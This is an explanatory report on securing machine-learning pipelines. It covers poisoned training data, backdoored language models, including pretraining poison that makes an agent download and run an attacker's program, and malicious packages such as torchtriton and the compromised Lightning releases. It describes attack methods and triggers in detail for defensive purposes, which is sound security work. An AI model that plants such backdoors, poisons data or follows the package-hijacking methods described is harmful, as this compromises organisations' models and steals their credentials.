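# Security of Machine-Learning Pipelines: DevSecOps for Training and Deploying Models

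## What a machine-learning pipeline is and what DevSecOps adds

A machine-learning pipeline is a chain of automated steps that turns data, code and downloaded models into a deployed model, meaning one that people or other programs use. The steps run from collecting data through training and testing to deployment and monitoring. Each step reads and writes files, such as datasets, software packages, trained models and test results, which engineers call artifacts. Securing a pipeline mostly means controlling who can change each artifact and detecting when someone has changed one. Many of the methods for this come from ordinary software engineering, where they are called DevSecOps.

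### From DevOps to DevSecOps

Software companies used to separate the developers who wrote programs from the operators who ran them. The two groups got in each other's way because developers wanted frequent updates and operators wanted a stable system. DevOps (development and operations) gives both groups shared goals and automates the steps from writing code to deploying it. *SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traces DevOps to Patrick Debois at the Agile Conference of 2008.

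That automation is called CI/CD. *Model training as a CI/CD system* (Park and Paul, 2021) defines continuous integration as merging changes into a system reliably and continuously, and continuous delivery as deploying them in the same way. For example, when a programmer submits a ten-line change, it starts a job on a machine called a runner, which builds the program, tests it, packages the result and, if nothing fails, releases it. This can happen many times a day.

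Security reviews traditionally came at the end of this process, when fixing a flaw meant going back to the beginning. DevSecOps moves them earlier. *DevSecOps Practices*, a draft guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that is open for comment until 9 November 2026, describes security that runs through the whole pipeline from the start. Practitioners call this "shifting left", because diagrams of software development run from left to right. The runner now also scans new code for risky patterns, compares the packages the program uses with lists of known vulnerabilities, and blocks any change that a colleague has not approved. NIST gives three reasons why companies are adopting DevSecOps: attackers now target development environments, modern software relies on outside components whose upkeep its users can barely see, and AI can automate repetitive work such as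 testing and deployment, which NIST says improves both speed and security.

### MLOps and continuous training

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers that a training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. MLOps applies DevOps to such programs. According to Google Cloud's *MLOps*, continuous integration then has to test data and models as well as code. The team also deploys something different, a training pipeline that in turn deploys a model.

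Google Cloud adds a third practice, continuous training, which it calls "a new property, unique to ML systems". It means automatically retraining and redeploying a model as new data arrive. Models need retraining because their weights stay fixed while the data they receive change. For example, when a company launches a product, customers start writing about it, and a model trained before the launch sorts their messages badly. Some teams retrain by hand and release a new model a couple of times a year. Others have the pipeline retrain automatically, on a schedule or whenever accuracy drops or the incoming data shift. Automatic retraining is riskier because a model can be released without anyone inspecting it.

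MLOps with security built in is called MLSecOps. The discussion of it below draws most on *Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. The guide grew out of an earlier Ericsson paper on telecom networks. Announcing the guide, Evans and Shorov (2025), of Dell and Ericsson, attribute the problem to a skills gap: software developers now have to handle datasets and models, data scientists now have to ship code, and neither group knows everything that can go wrong.

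### One weekly run

Suppose a company uses a language model to sort customer messages into billing, deliveries, cancellations and fraud reports. It downloaded an open-weight model (one whose weights are publicly available) from a model hub, a public site such as Hugging Face. Every Monday, it fine-tunes the model, which means training it further, on its own customer messages. Google Cloud wrote its guidance mainly for predictive systems, but *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), a survey of attacks, describes language-model pipelines as having the same structure with different data, model and evaluation blocks.

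Early on Monday a scheduler starts a script that copies recent messages and their labels from the customer database into a raw dataset. More people can alter this dataset than any other file in the run. Customers write the text, and support staff supply the labels, because each time an agent moves a wrongly sorted message, the correction goes into the database. The data engineer controls the script, and the database administrator controls the database it reads from.

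A preparation script then removes names and duplicates and splits the data into a training set and a test set. The data engineer can change this script too. The pipeline checks the data before training starts. Google Cloud advises stopping the run if the data break the expected format, but treating a large shift in their statistics as a reason to retrain. Retraining is sensible when a product launch causes the shift, but it is a poor defence against somebody who floods the inbox on purpose, since the two shifts can look alike.

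The training job runs on a rented machine with graphics processors. It combines the prepared data, the base model from the hub, the training code with its configuration file, and a container image that bundles the software packages the code needs. The data scientist edits the code and the configuration. Strangers control the packages and the base model. The MLOps engineer administers the runner, and the cloud provider controls the hardware. The job produces a new set of weights.

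Next the pipeline scores the new model on the test set and compares it with the model in production. Google Cloud recommends also checking separate groups of customers, such as those in different regions, because a model can improve on average but get much worse for one group. Anyone who can edit the test set or the pass mark can control whether a model passes without changing the model itself.

A model that passes goes into the model registry, the company's own store of versions. A deployment job copies it to the servers, where it handles a small share of messages at first and later all of them. Anyone who can write to the registry or has the deployment job's password can substitute another file. Once the model is deployed, a monitoring system tracks its outputs and errors, and staff corrections go into next Monday's dataset. The pipeline also logs which versions of each component the run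 used, who or what started it, where each artifact is stored, and which earlier model to restore if this one fails. An intruder who can edit the log can hide much of any other tampering.

### Hashes and signatures

At each handover, the company wants to check that the file it is about to use is the one the previous step produced. It can do this with a cryptographic hash, a function that turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length (64 characters in the common SHA-256 format). The same file always gives the same string, changing a single bit gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash. The training job can therefore record the hash of the new weights, and the deployment job can recompute it and check that the two match. Engineers also use hashes to pin dependencies, which means fixing each one to an exact version.

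A hash check is reliable only if the recorded hash comes from a trusted source, because the check still passes if an intruder replaces both the weights and the recorded hash. A digital signature addresses this with a pair of keys. The signer uses a private key to compute a signature from the file's hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file. The check does not show that the file is harmless or that nobody has stolen the private key. OpenSSF points out that signing models protects nobody unless the recipient verifies the signature and confirms that it comes from an appropriate source.

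### Where models differ from other software

So far the company could copy its security programme from any competent software firm. Three properties of models get in the way.

A model's behaviour depends on its data as much as on its code. In an example from OpenSSF, a configuration file tells the pipeline to draw half its training data from each of two sources, and an attacker changes the split to 70/30 in favour of the less carefully curated one. The model gets worse, but rechecking the records finds nothing because every record has already passed its checks. Code scanners help little with such attacks. OpenSSF concedes that they catch a dangerous file permission but not an evaluation script that tests too little.

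Reviewers cannot check a model's weights the way they check source code. After a full fine-tuning run, nearly all of the weights, perhaps several billion numbers, differ slightly from the previous version's, and a reviewer cannot tell from reading them how the model's behaviour will change. Reviewers can check a compiled program without reading the compiled file, because they can read its source code and, with care, build an identical file from it. OpenSSF expects that training pipelines will rarely produce the same model twice, and suggests testing for "approximate" reproduction, which presumably leaves room for a small, deliberate change. Security teams therefore rely on testing the model's behaviour, but tests can miss a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. OpenSSF also proposes running the tests inside protected hardware that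 issues a signed statement of the model, the test set and the score. This keeps people from lying about the score but does not make the model any easier to inspect.

Finally, retraining changes the product even when nobody has changed the code. The company releases 52 models a year and might not edit its training script once. DevSecOps checks usually start when a programmer submits something, so retraining alone would not usually trigger them. OpenSSF adds that frequent releases leave too little time for manual review, and that an attacker can spread poisoning, the corruption of training data, in small amounts over many retraining cycles. The company can easily start its checks whenever new data or new weights appear, but knowing what to check for is harder.

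### Four attacker positions

What an attacker can do to the company depends mainly on where he stands.

An outsider can contribute data without any access to the company's systems, because anybody with an email address can put text into Monday's training set. In OpenSSF's scenario, an attacker slips forged records into a spam filter's training data, and the finished model passes malicious emails as safe. The sorting company has some protection because its own staff assign the labels. If it added a button for customers to report wrongly sorted messages and trained on the reports, outsiders could set labels too.

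The publisher of a package or model, or somebody who has taken over the publisher's account, gets in when the company downloads it. One of OpenSSF's examples is a plotting library that draws graphs as expected while copying the training data out. *Strategies for the Integration of Software Supply Chain Security in DevSecOps CI/CD* (Chandramouli, Kautz and Torres-Arias, 2024) also lists naming collisions as a form of supply-chain attack, in which somebody uploads a public package under the name of a company's internal one and the build fetches the wrong package. Such an attacker may never have heard of the company, since a single upload can reach everyone who installs it.

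Credentials are passwords, keys and tokens. Anyone who steals one can do whatever its owner can, such as edit the test set or replace the weights in the registry. Chandramouli and colleagues describe attackers who take credentials from a build system and use them to sign malicious software, which then passes signature checks. According to *Towards Secure MLOps*, researchers at IBM X-Force showed that an attacker with valid credentials could poison training data and steal models on widely used platforms, including Azure Machine Learning and Google Cloud Vertex AI. I think this mostly reflects how much one account can access, rather than a special weakness of those platforms. A malicious employee could do the same things with their own credentials.

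The user of the deployed model can only send inputs and see the outputs. He might word a message so that it lands in the wrong queue. If the company let outsiders query the model directly, he could send thousands of queries and train a copy on the answers, or try to work out what was in the training data. Here customers see little more than which department replies, so copying would be slow. But in this company the user is also the outside contributor of data, so a message that fools the model on Thursday is in the training set on Monday.

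### Nine stages and ten risks

OpenSSF divides the life of a model into nine stages and matches each to the relevant entries in the *Machine Learning Security Top 10*, a list by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a community that catalogues security flaws. The entries include model skewing, which is the gradual distortion of the data on which a model retrains. A transfer-learning attack plants behaviour in a pre-trained model that survives fine-tuning, while model poisoning tampers with the weights or the training process. Model inversion reconstructs training data from a model's outputs, and membership inference reveals whether a particular record was in the training set. Output integrity attacks corrupt the model's answers, and OpenSSF also uses the term for attacks that overload the service providing them.

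| Stage | OWASP risks | One of OpenSSF's scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and design | All ten | The design leaves the model file without encryption or access controls |
| Data engineering | Data poisoning, supply chain, model skewing | An attacker keeps feeding misleading content into a feedback loop |
| Experimentation | Supply chain, transfer learning, model poisoning | An insider fine-tunes the model to err on a trigger phrase |
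| Pipeline development and testing | Data poisoning, supply chain, model poisoning | Poisoned test data let an inaccurate model pass |
| Continuous integration | Supply chain | Hidden layers in the model react to a trigger phrase |
| Continuous delivery or deployment | Supply chain, model poisoning | An intruder swaps the model package before release |
| Continuous training | Data poisoning, supply chain, model skewing, model poisoning | An insider replaces the base weights just before retraining |
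| Model serving | Input manipulation, model inversion, membership inference, model theft, supply chain, output integrity | A malicious file gets past a malware detector |
| Monitoring | Input manipulation, data poisoning, model skewing, output integrity | Odd but harmless inputs set off so many alerts that staff ignore them |

Supply-chain attacks appear in every row except monitoring, and they are the only entry for continuous integration. They are the part of the problem most like ordinary software security, and the part where a company can reuse the most tools. The table is a checklist, so the number of rows an attack appears in does not measure how often it happens. The scenarios are illustrations, OWASP still marks its list as a draft, and the categories overlap. For example, a doctored model from a hub could count as a supply-chain attack or a transfer-learning attack. Model poisoning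 under continuous training does not apply to the sorting company, because OpenSSF lists it there only for federated learning, in which several parties send updates to a shared model.

OpenSSF says that many attacks specific to models have only probabilistic defences, which work poorly against an adversary who can try many times. A malicious customer can do this because he can write to the company as often as he likes.

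## Poisoned training data and checks on data entering the pipeline

A customer who wants to corrupt the sorting company's model has to work through its training procedure, which takes a batch of examples, measures how far the model's answers are from the labels, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. A mislabelled message shifts the weights about as much as a correctly labelled one. If 30 requests to cancel a subscription are labelled "billing" and 3,000 are labelled "cancellations", the correct labels outweigh the wrong ones. But if 30 messages contain an invented order reference, "Kestrel-9", and all are labelled "billing", there are no correctly labelled examples to counteract them, because no other message mentions Kestrel-9. The model can then learn that Kestrel-9 means billing while sorting everything else as well as before.

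### Lower accuracy, backdoors and skewed feedback

Some attackers only want to make a model worse. The damage they do depends on the share of the training data that is bad, because good data counteracts it. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of language models that differed only in whether a share ε of the training text was corrupt, then compared their perplexity on clean text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). A perplexity of 20 is equivalent to choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed a power law, Δ ≈ Cεᵃ, so diluting the corrupt text with clean text reduces the damage.

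The exponent a was not a whole number, although a simple argument predicts a = 2. A clean model is at a minimum of the loss, so if a little poison shifts it by a distance proportional to ε, the loss should rise in proportion to ε². Halder and colleagues suggest that the exponent is fractional because of rare examples that carry a lot of information, since a training procedure that learns more from such examples also gives poison more influence. They prove this for a simplified regression model and offer it as a hypothesis for language models.

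An attacker who plants a backdoor wants the model to perform well enough that the company deploys it. Suppose the model routes support messages and the attacker chooses "Kestrel-9" as the trigger. The attacker can send genuine billing questions that mention Kestrel-9 and let the support staff label them correctly, so the attack doesn't require wrong labels. Later, the attacker mentions Kestrel-9 in a suspicious refund demand, and the model sends it to the billing team instead of the fraud team. The backdoor does not change the model's test score, because the company's test set has no messages about Kestrel-9. Adding more ordinary messages to the training data does little to weaken the backdoor, because none of them pairs Kestrel-9 with a different label.

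Skewing through feedback is slower and needs no trigger. Suppose a gang charges stolen cards and wants its victims' reports to go to billing, where nobody will block the card. Every week its members send hundreds of messages that look like fraud reports ("I don't recognise this payment") but turn out to be about a purchase the sender forgot. Agents correctly move them from fraud to billing. Monday's run trains the model on these corrections, and it starts sending real fraud reports to billing too. An agent who answers one of those reports without moving it in effect confirms the mistake. Each run uses data the previous model helped sort, so the error can grow without any one week standing out.

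*AI Data Security* (2025), written by the US National Security Agency with the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK, calls for verification and validation every time new data or user feedback enters a model. It also says feedback should meet the same security standards as the original training data. The sorting company would therefore need to run these checks every Monday. The test set's labels must come from somewhere other than the weekly corrections, because a model trained on skewed corrections will pass a test built from them.

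### Getting poison into web-scale datasets

Before the company downloaded its base model, the model was trained on a large part of the public web, where outsiders can also publish. Until 2023, most research on poisoning assumed that an attacker could alter the training data and studied the effects. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two cheap ways for an attacker to get poisoned examples into the data.

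Split-view poisoning works on datasets that list web addresses and leave the downloading to users. Maintainers of image collections often publish only addresses and captions, because of storage costs, privacy or copyright, and users may fetch the images years later. By then some of the domain names have expired, and anyone who buys one can replace the images at the old addresses, though not the captions. Carlini and colleagues checked which domains in ten such datasets were for sale in May and August 2022. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. Older datasets were more exposed because more of their domains had expired.

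Frontrunning poisoning works on moderated sites such as Wikipedia. Moderators revert vandalism within minutes on average, but many datasets use periodic snapshots of the site. Wikipedia's snapshot procedure went through the articles in a documented order, so an attacker could predict to the minute when it would reach a given article and edit the article just beforehand. The edit would then stay in the snapshot, and in the training data of everyone who used it, even after a moderator reverted it on the site.

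Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. They warned the maintainers of all ten image datasets, and six adopted the recommended hash checks, so the $60 price from 2023 is out of date.

### The 250-document study

Researchers had usually stated how much data an attacker must poison as a percentage of the training set. This made large models look safer, because they train on more data. At 0.1%, an attacker would have to plant 260 million tokens in a training set of 260 billion. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether an attack's success depends on that percentage.

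The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (roughly, weights) from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to make the best use of a fixed amount of computation. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that number of tokens. For each of these eight set-ups, they mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data at random positions. They repeated every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

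Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of an ordinary text, followed by the trigger `<SUDO>` and then 400 to 900 tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. A model that learned the pattern would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. Few attackers would want this, but researchers can test for it while the first stage of training is still running. A backdoor that makes a model ignore its safety training can be detected only after that training.

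The researchers gave each model 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and computed the perplexity of its output. Gibberish has high perplexity because random tokens are hard to predict. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. Small and large models acquired the backdoor after training on about the same number of poisoned documents, although by then the largest had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

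The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them total 420,000 tokens. Dividing that total by the number of tokens in each standard training set gives the poisoned share.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share | One poisoned token in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 29,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00105% | 95,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 333,000 |
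| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 619,000 |

The poisoned share of the training data falls by a factor of more than 20 from the top row to the bottom, yet the attack works equally well. If this continues at larger sizes, bigger training sets help the attacker, because they draw on more places where he can plant text and he doesn't need to plant any more of it.

Souly and colleagues then tried a different backdoor, which makes a model switch from English to German. To save money, they resumed training an existing open 6.9-billion-parameter model from its halfway point. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their percentage of the training data. Packing more of them into each batch made the attack less efficient, and the researchers guess that a model needs a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data to learn the backdoor. Further training on clean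 data slowly weakened the backdoor.

The experiment closest to the sorting company's situation concerned fine-tuning. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase followed them. Even when they varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the backdoor worked. They found the same when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public interface. A company therefore probably can't rely on collecting more clean messages to prevent a backdoor.

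The study has limits. Gibberish is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could teach, and Anthropic restricts the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". No model tested had more than 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues also report that the backdoors they planted in pretraining (the first stage of training, on general text) did not survive post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that the result makes poisoning more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

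### Results from 2026

Two of these doubts now have partial answers. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a harmful behaviour planted in pretraining survived clean post-training. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned, and turned each into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent download a program from the attacker's address and run it. The trigger could be any file path containing the word "anthropic", which an employee of that company might type in a normal request.

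The wording of the poisoned documents greatly affected the attack's success rate. Some documents imitated conversations in which the agent met the trigger and ran the command. Others stated the rule in plain prose, for example in a programmer's note that a certain path now runs a certain installation step. After post-training, the success rate in the largest model was 92.7% with the prose documents and 3.2% with the imitated conversations. The rate for prose was 51.9% in the middle model and 13.1% in the smallest. These rates are high partly because Hu and colleagues counted a prompt as a success if any one of 32 attempts produced the command, though they argue that a real attacker also gets many attempts. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols hidden in text the agent reads, the largest model's rate was only 10.5%.

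The 0.1% share came to about 500,000 documents, not 250. With the rare-string trigger, the agent ran the command on 20% of prompts at that dose and on 1.4% when the team cut the number to 2,500. Each figure comes from a single run, and a dose in between was less effective than the lowest one, so the exact numbers mean little. Still, the sharp drop suggests that a reliable and complicated backdoor takes far more than 250 documents, at least in models of this size.

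Planting documents is also harder than writing them, because developers filter what they collect. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much text would get through if an attacker posted it as comments on other people's websites. The study simulated the posting on stored copies of pages to avoid harming real sites. About 3.4% of 181,857 crawled pages had comments. The tool that extracts text from a page kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those survived one open dataset's rules on format, language and quality. Multiplied together, these rates imply that planted comments could reach the dataset from about 0.13% of crawled pages.

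At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages to place 250 documents. By the same figures, an attacker who first picked out the pages with comments would need about 6,300, provided that every site accepted the post. Automated posting makes either feasible. However, some developers also have a language model rewrite the text they collect. This removed gibberish of the kind that Souly and colleagues used, but about two-thirds of planted false claims survived.

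Graf and colleagues then trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over its rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, the largest model preferred the attacker's choice 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After instruction tuning, a common first stage of post-training, the difference fell to 2.6 points. Larger models kept less of the effect than smaller ones, the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found. The results may differ because the two teams used different kinds of poison. Post-training on ordinary conversations plausibly affects how a model compares two firms, but those conversations never include a trigger. This cannot be the whole explanation, since the imitated conversations also had a trigger and mostly failed. Whether poison survives post-training seems to depend on how the attacker writes it,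 and nobody has published a test at the size of today's leading models.

### Checks on incoming data

The sorting company can decide in advance which sources it will accept data from, and NSA advises using authoritative ones as far as possible. A list of approved sources keeps out a dataset that a data scientist found on a forum, but it doesn't help if an approved source is compromised, for example because an attacker bought its domain. It also does little for the company's main source, an inbox that anyone can write to. For a base model, NSA suggests asking the developer to certify that the training data contained no known compromised material. A developer could honestly certify this and still supply a model with a backdoor, because a careful attacker's documents would not be known to be compromised. For web text, Graf and colleagues propose that developers remove comments or place less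 trust in pages with open comment forms.

When data arrive, the company should copy them, hash the copy, and train only from that frozen snapshot. If the publisher supplied a hash, the company should compare the two. Checking the hashes stops split-view poisoning, because a replaced file no longer matches the hash on record. It also detects edits made to the training set between the database export and the training job. However, Carlini and colleagues point out that a picture fails the check even if a website has merely resized it, so some legitimate data are lost too. The checks also miss poisoned customer messages and frontrunning, in which the poison is already in place when the snapshot is taken.

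Keeping every snapshot of the training data, instead of overwriting last week's, makes an attack easier to undo, though it doesn't prevent one. NSA recommends a database where users can add entries but not alter old ones, with each revision signed by the person who made it. If the company learns in June that somebody has been skewing its data since March, it can find the first bad snapshot, remove that person's messages from all the later ones and retrain. Without the old versions, it would have to guess which of a dozen models to trust. NSA accepts that a company may need to delete old data that is no longer relevant, but each deletion makes such an investigation harder.

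Quarantine, which means holding new data for a while before training on them, is the natural defense against frontrunning. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues recommend waiting and then applying the moderators' corrections before releasing the snapshot. They also suggest visiting the articles in random order so that nobody can time an edit. In the sorting company, a two-week delay would give the fraud team time to close fake accounts and agents time to correct each other's labels, but the model would also learn about new products two weeks late. Quarantine does not stop poison that goes unnoticed during the delay, which includes most well-made backdoors.

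While data are in quarantine, filters can look for duplicates and outliers. A duplicate filter removes a message sent 500 times, and an outlier filter would probably flag hundreds of random tokens in a row. Neither is much use against poisoned text written in varied, ordinary prose. The duplicate filter that Graf and colleagues tested did not change how many planted comments survived. Hu and colleagues had a language model write their documents from 10,000 topics in up to 50 styles, so no two needed to look alike.

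Filtering is harder still because an attack can need so few examples. If an attacker needs 250 examples and sends 5,000, a filter that catches 95% of them still lets through the 250 he needs. A stricter filter can also discard legitimate data, such as the first messages about a new product, because they are outliers too.

The last check limits how much any one contributor can add. If the company accepts at most five messages per customer, a single account cannot flood the training set. The limit has to cover the whole training set, because an account allowed five messages a week could add 250 in under a year. Staff also need a limit, or a second person to review a sample of their corrections, since one dishonest agent can set many labels. An attacker can get around the customer limit by opening more accounts, but adding 250 messages would then take 50 convincing accounts instead of one. The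 limit's effectiveness therefore depends on how well the company can tell real customers from invented ones.

### A defence with a proof

Even with all of these checks, the company does not know how much poisoned data it can tolerate. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) presents a method for calculating this amount. The method splits the training set into many non-overlapping parts, trains a separate model on each, and has the models vote on every new input. A hash function assigns each example to a part based only on the example's content, so adding, removing or reordering other examples cannot move it. Training must also be repeatable, so that the same part always produces the same model. Levine and Feizi ensured this by sorting the examples and fixing the random seed.

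Suppose the sorting company trains 240 models this way, and a message arrives reporting a stolen card. Of the 240 models, 160 vote for "fraud", 70 for "billing" and 10 for the other two departments. An attacker who adds one message to the training set changes only one part of it, and so affects only one model. At worst, that model switches its vote from fraud to billing, which makes the count 159 to 71 and shrinks the margin from 90 to 88. After 45 added messages, the count is at worst 115 to 115. If ties go to fraud, the answer is still fraud, so the method tolerates 45 poisoned messages. If ties go to billing, it tolerates 44. In general, the method tolerates a number of poisoned messages equal to half the winning margin, rounded down. If the runner-up wins ties, one is subtracted from the margin before halving.

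Editing a message counts as two changes, because it removes the old version from one part and may add the new version to another, so the company can tolerate only 22 edited messages. The proof makes no assumption about what the poison contains or how clever the attacker is. It also covers backdoors. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), a message with a trigger gets the same protection as any other, as long as the trigger would not fool a clean model by itself. The guarantee applies to one message at a time and means only that the poison cannot change the answer, so an answer that would have been wrong with clean data stays wrong.

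A narrow vote gives little protection, and votes get narrower as the task gets harder. On MNIST, a standard dataset with 60,000 handwritten digits for training, Levine and Feizi could guarantee predictions for at least half of the test images against more than 500 added training images. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small colour photographs for training, they could guarantee predictions for half of the test images against nine added images.

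*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) refines this method by using each example to train several models, which gives somewhat better guarantees. There may not be much more to gain. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that this kind of voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, if its conjecture is true and each model learns from its data as efficiently as any method can.

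The defence loses accuracy because each model trains on so little data. If the company has 48,000 labelled messages, each of the 240 models trains on 200 of them. Levine and Feizi have a variant for attackers who can change only labels, in which every model trains on all the inputs but only its own part's labels. On MNIST, this variant tolerated more than 600 changed labels for at least half of the test images and kept an accuracy of just over 93%. Ordinary networks exceed 99% on the same task, so the variant gives up a lot of accuracy to protect against an attack that may never happen.

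Training in the basic method need not take much more computing than usual, since the 240 models together are trained on the same 48,000 messages that one model would have used. In the label-only variant, each model processes the whole set, so the work grows with the number of models. The larger increase comes after deployment, when every incoming message has to pass through all 240 models. This may be acceptable for a small classifier, but running 240 fine-tuned copies of a language model would cost about 240 times as much as running one, so the company might use the vote only for messages where a mistake would be serious, such as possible fraud reports.

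The vote works well with the limit on contributors. At five messages per customer, nine fake accounts can add 45 messages, which is not enough to change the answer about the stolen card, though a tenth account might change it. But the guarantee covers only the messages that the company divides among the models. All 240 models start from the same downloaded base model, and if its developer trained it on poisoned text, they can all have the same backdoor and vote for the same wrong answer.

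## Software packages and containers the pipeline depends on

A malicious software package can harm the sorting company directly, whereas poisoned data can do so only through the model trained on it. The package runs with the same access as the training job, so it can read the customer messages and the passwords for the database and the registry.

### Installing a package

When a data scientist runs `pip install lightning`, pip, the standard installer for Python, looks up the name on the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public site where anyone can upload packages. By default, pip chooses the newest stable version that works on that machine. It then finds the package's dependencies, which are other packages that its developers chose to rely on, and repeats the process for each of their dependencies. Developers usually specify a range of acceptable versions, such as "version 2.1 or later", so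 the same command can install different code from one day to the next.

Code in a Python package can run during installation, when a program imports the package, or whenever Python starts. Some packages arrive as source code with a build script, which pip runs during installation. OffSeq's *nebulallm (PyPI) · Malicious Code* (2026) describes a typosquatting package that ran harmful code at this stage. In typosquatting, an attacker chooses a name that people might type or pick by mistake. Ready-built packages, called wheels, have no build script, but importing one runs the code in its `__init__.py` file.

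The least obvious way for a package to run malicious code is through Python's start-up process. According to Real Python's *Supply Chain Security for the Age of AI-Speed Exploits*, Python runs code from `.pth` files and `sitecustomize.py` when it starts, even if nobody imports the package that installed them. On 17 November 2026, an attacker used a `.pth` file in two releases of agent-framework, Microsoft's toolkit for building AI agents. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026) reports that the toolkit worked as usual while the malware collected passwords and keys. Pip is itself a Python program, so uninstalling the package with pip would have run the malware again. The security company StepSecurity therefore advised isolating affected machines before starting Python or pip on them.

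### Why machine-learning environments are exposed

A fine-tuning job needs packages for arithmetic on graphics processors, splitting text into tokens, reading datasets, downloading models and logging results. An engineer might choose ten packages and end up installing a hundred or more, because those ten depend on others. Anyone who takes over the account that publishes one of them can run code in the training job.

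A package such as PyTorch, the most widely used library for training models, has to match the machine's graphics processor and its supporting software. PyTorch publishes separate builds for different setups on its own index, so engineers often tell pip to search that index as well as PyPI. Some also install nightly versions, built automatically from PyTorch's latest code, to get new features or support for new hardware early. Engineers who follow nightly versions accept new code every day, with less testing than a stable release gets.

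Data scientists can also install packages from notebooks, documents in which they write code and run it piece by piece. Installing a package takes one line, and no colleague has to approve it. The code runs under the data scientist's own account, often next to real customer data. AI coding agents can do the same, and Real Python warns that they may install packages under made-up names that an attacker could have registered. The passwords on these machines are also valuable to attackers. The agent-framework malware copied credential files for Hugging Face and for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

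### Torchtriton and dependency confusion

In December 2022, PyTorch's nightly builds depended on a package called torchtriton, which existed only on PyTorch's own index. Someone registered the unclaimed name on PyPI and uploaded a copy containing a malicious program. This kind of naming collision is called dependency confusion. When pip searches several indexes, it combines the results and normally installs the highest version, and an attacker can choose any version number. PyTorch describes the outcome as PyPI taking precedence over its own index. People who installed the Linux nightly build through pip between 25 and 30 December got the malicious torchtriton automatically as a dependency.

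The malicious program ran when code imported triton, which PyTorch did not do by default, so not everyone who installed it had data stolen. It collected the machine's name, the user's name and all environment variables, where many training jobs keep their passwords. It also read the user's SSH keys, which give access to other machines, and the first 1,000 files in the home directory. It skipped files of 99,999 bytes or more, a limit that excluded model weights but not keys. It sent the data out disguised as DNS queries, the requests computers use to look up internet addresses. Many companies let these through even when they block other outgoing traffic.

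PyTorch learned of the package on 30 December. It renamed its dependency pytorch-triton, registered a harmless package under the new name on PyPI, and withdrew the affected nightly builds. The uploader later claimed that they had no malicious intent and had deleted the data, according to Wiz's *pytorch nightly torchtriton dependency compromise* (2022). Nobody outside could verify these claims, so anyone affected still had to replace their keys.

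Reserving the internal name would have prevented the torchtriton attack, but it would not have protected users of PyTorch Lightning, a popular toolkit for organising training code. On 30 April 2026 an attacker published versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 of the real package, `lightning`. In *Anatomy of the Lightning PyPI compromise*, an analysis for the security company Safety, Costa found 19 lines added near the top of the file that runs on import. They started a background process that downloaded a second program to search for cloud and GitHub credentials. The project's GitHub page listed neither release, and the uploads were made with a different version of Python than the previous genuine one. Costa concludes that the attacker probably had valid publishing credentials and bypassed the project's usual release process. Lightning AI, the company behind the toolkit, had not disclosed how the attacker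 got them.

### Locking packages and images

A lock file lists every package in an environment, including indirect dependencies, with an exact version and the hashes of the acceptable files. Pip's `--require-hashes` option stops installation if a file's hash does not match. A lock file made before Christmas 2022 would have stopped the false torchtriton, because its hash differed from the real one's. Many users install packages without a lock file. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations took the newest version, based on download counts during an attack on that package in March 2026. The report also warns that the common command `pip freeze` does not produce a lock file, since it records versions but no hashes.

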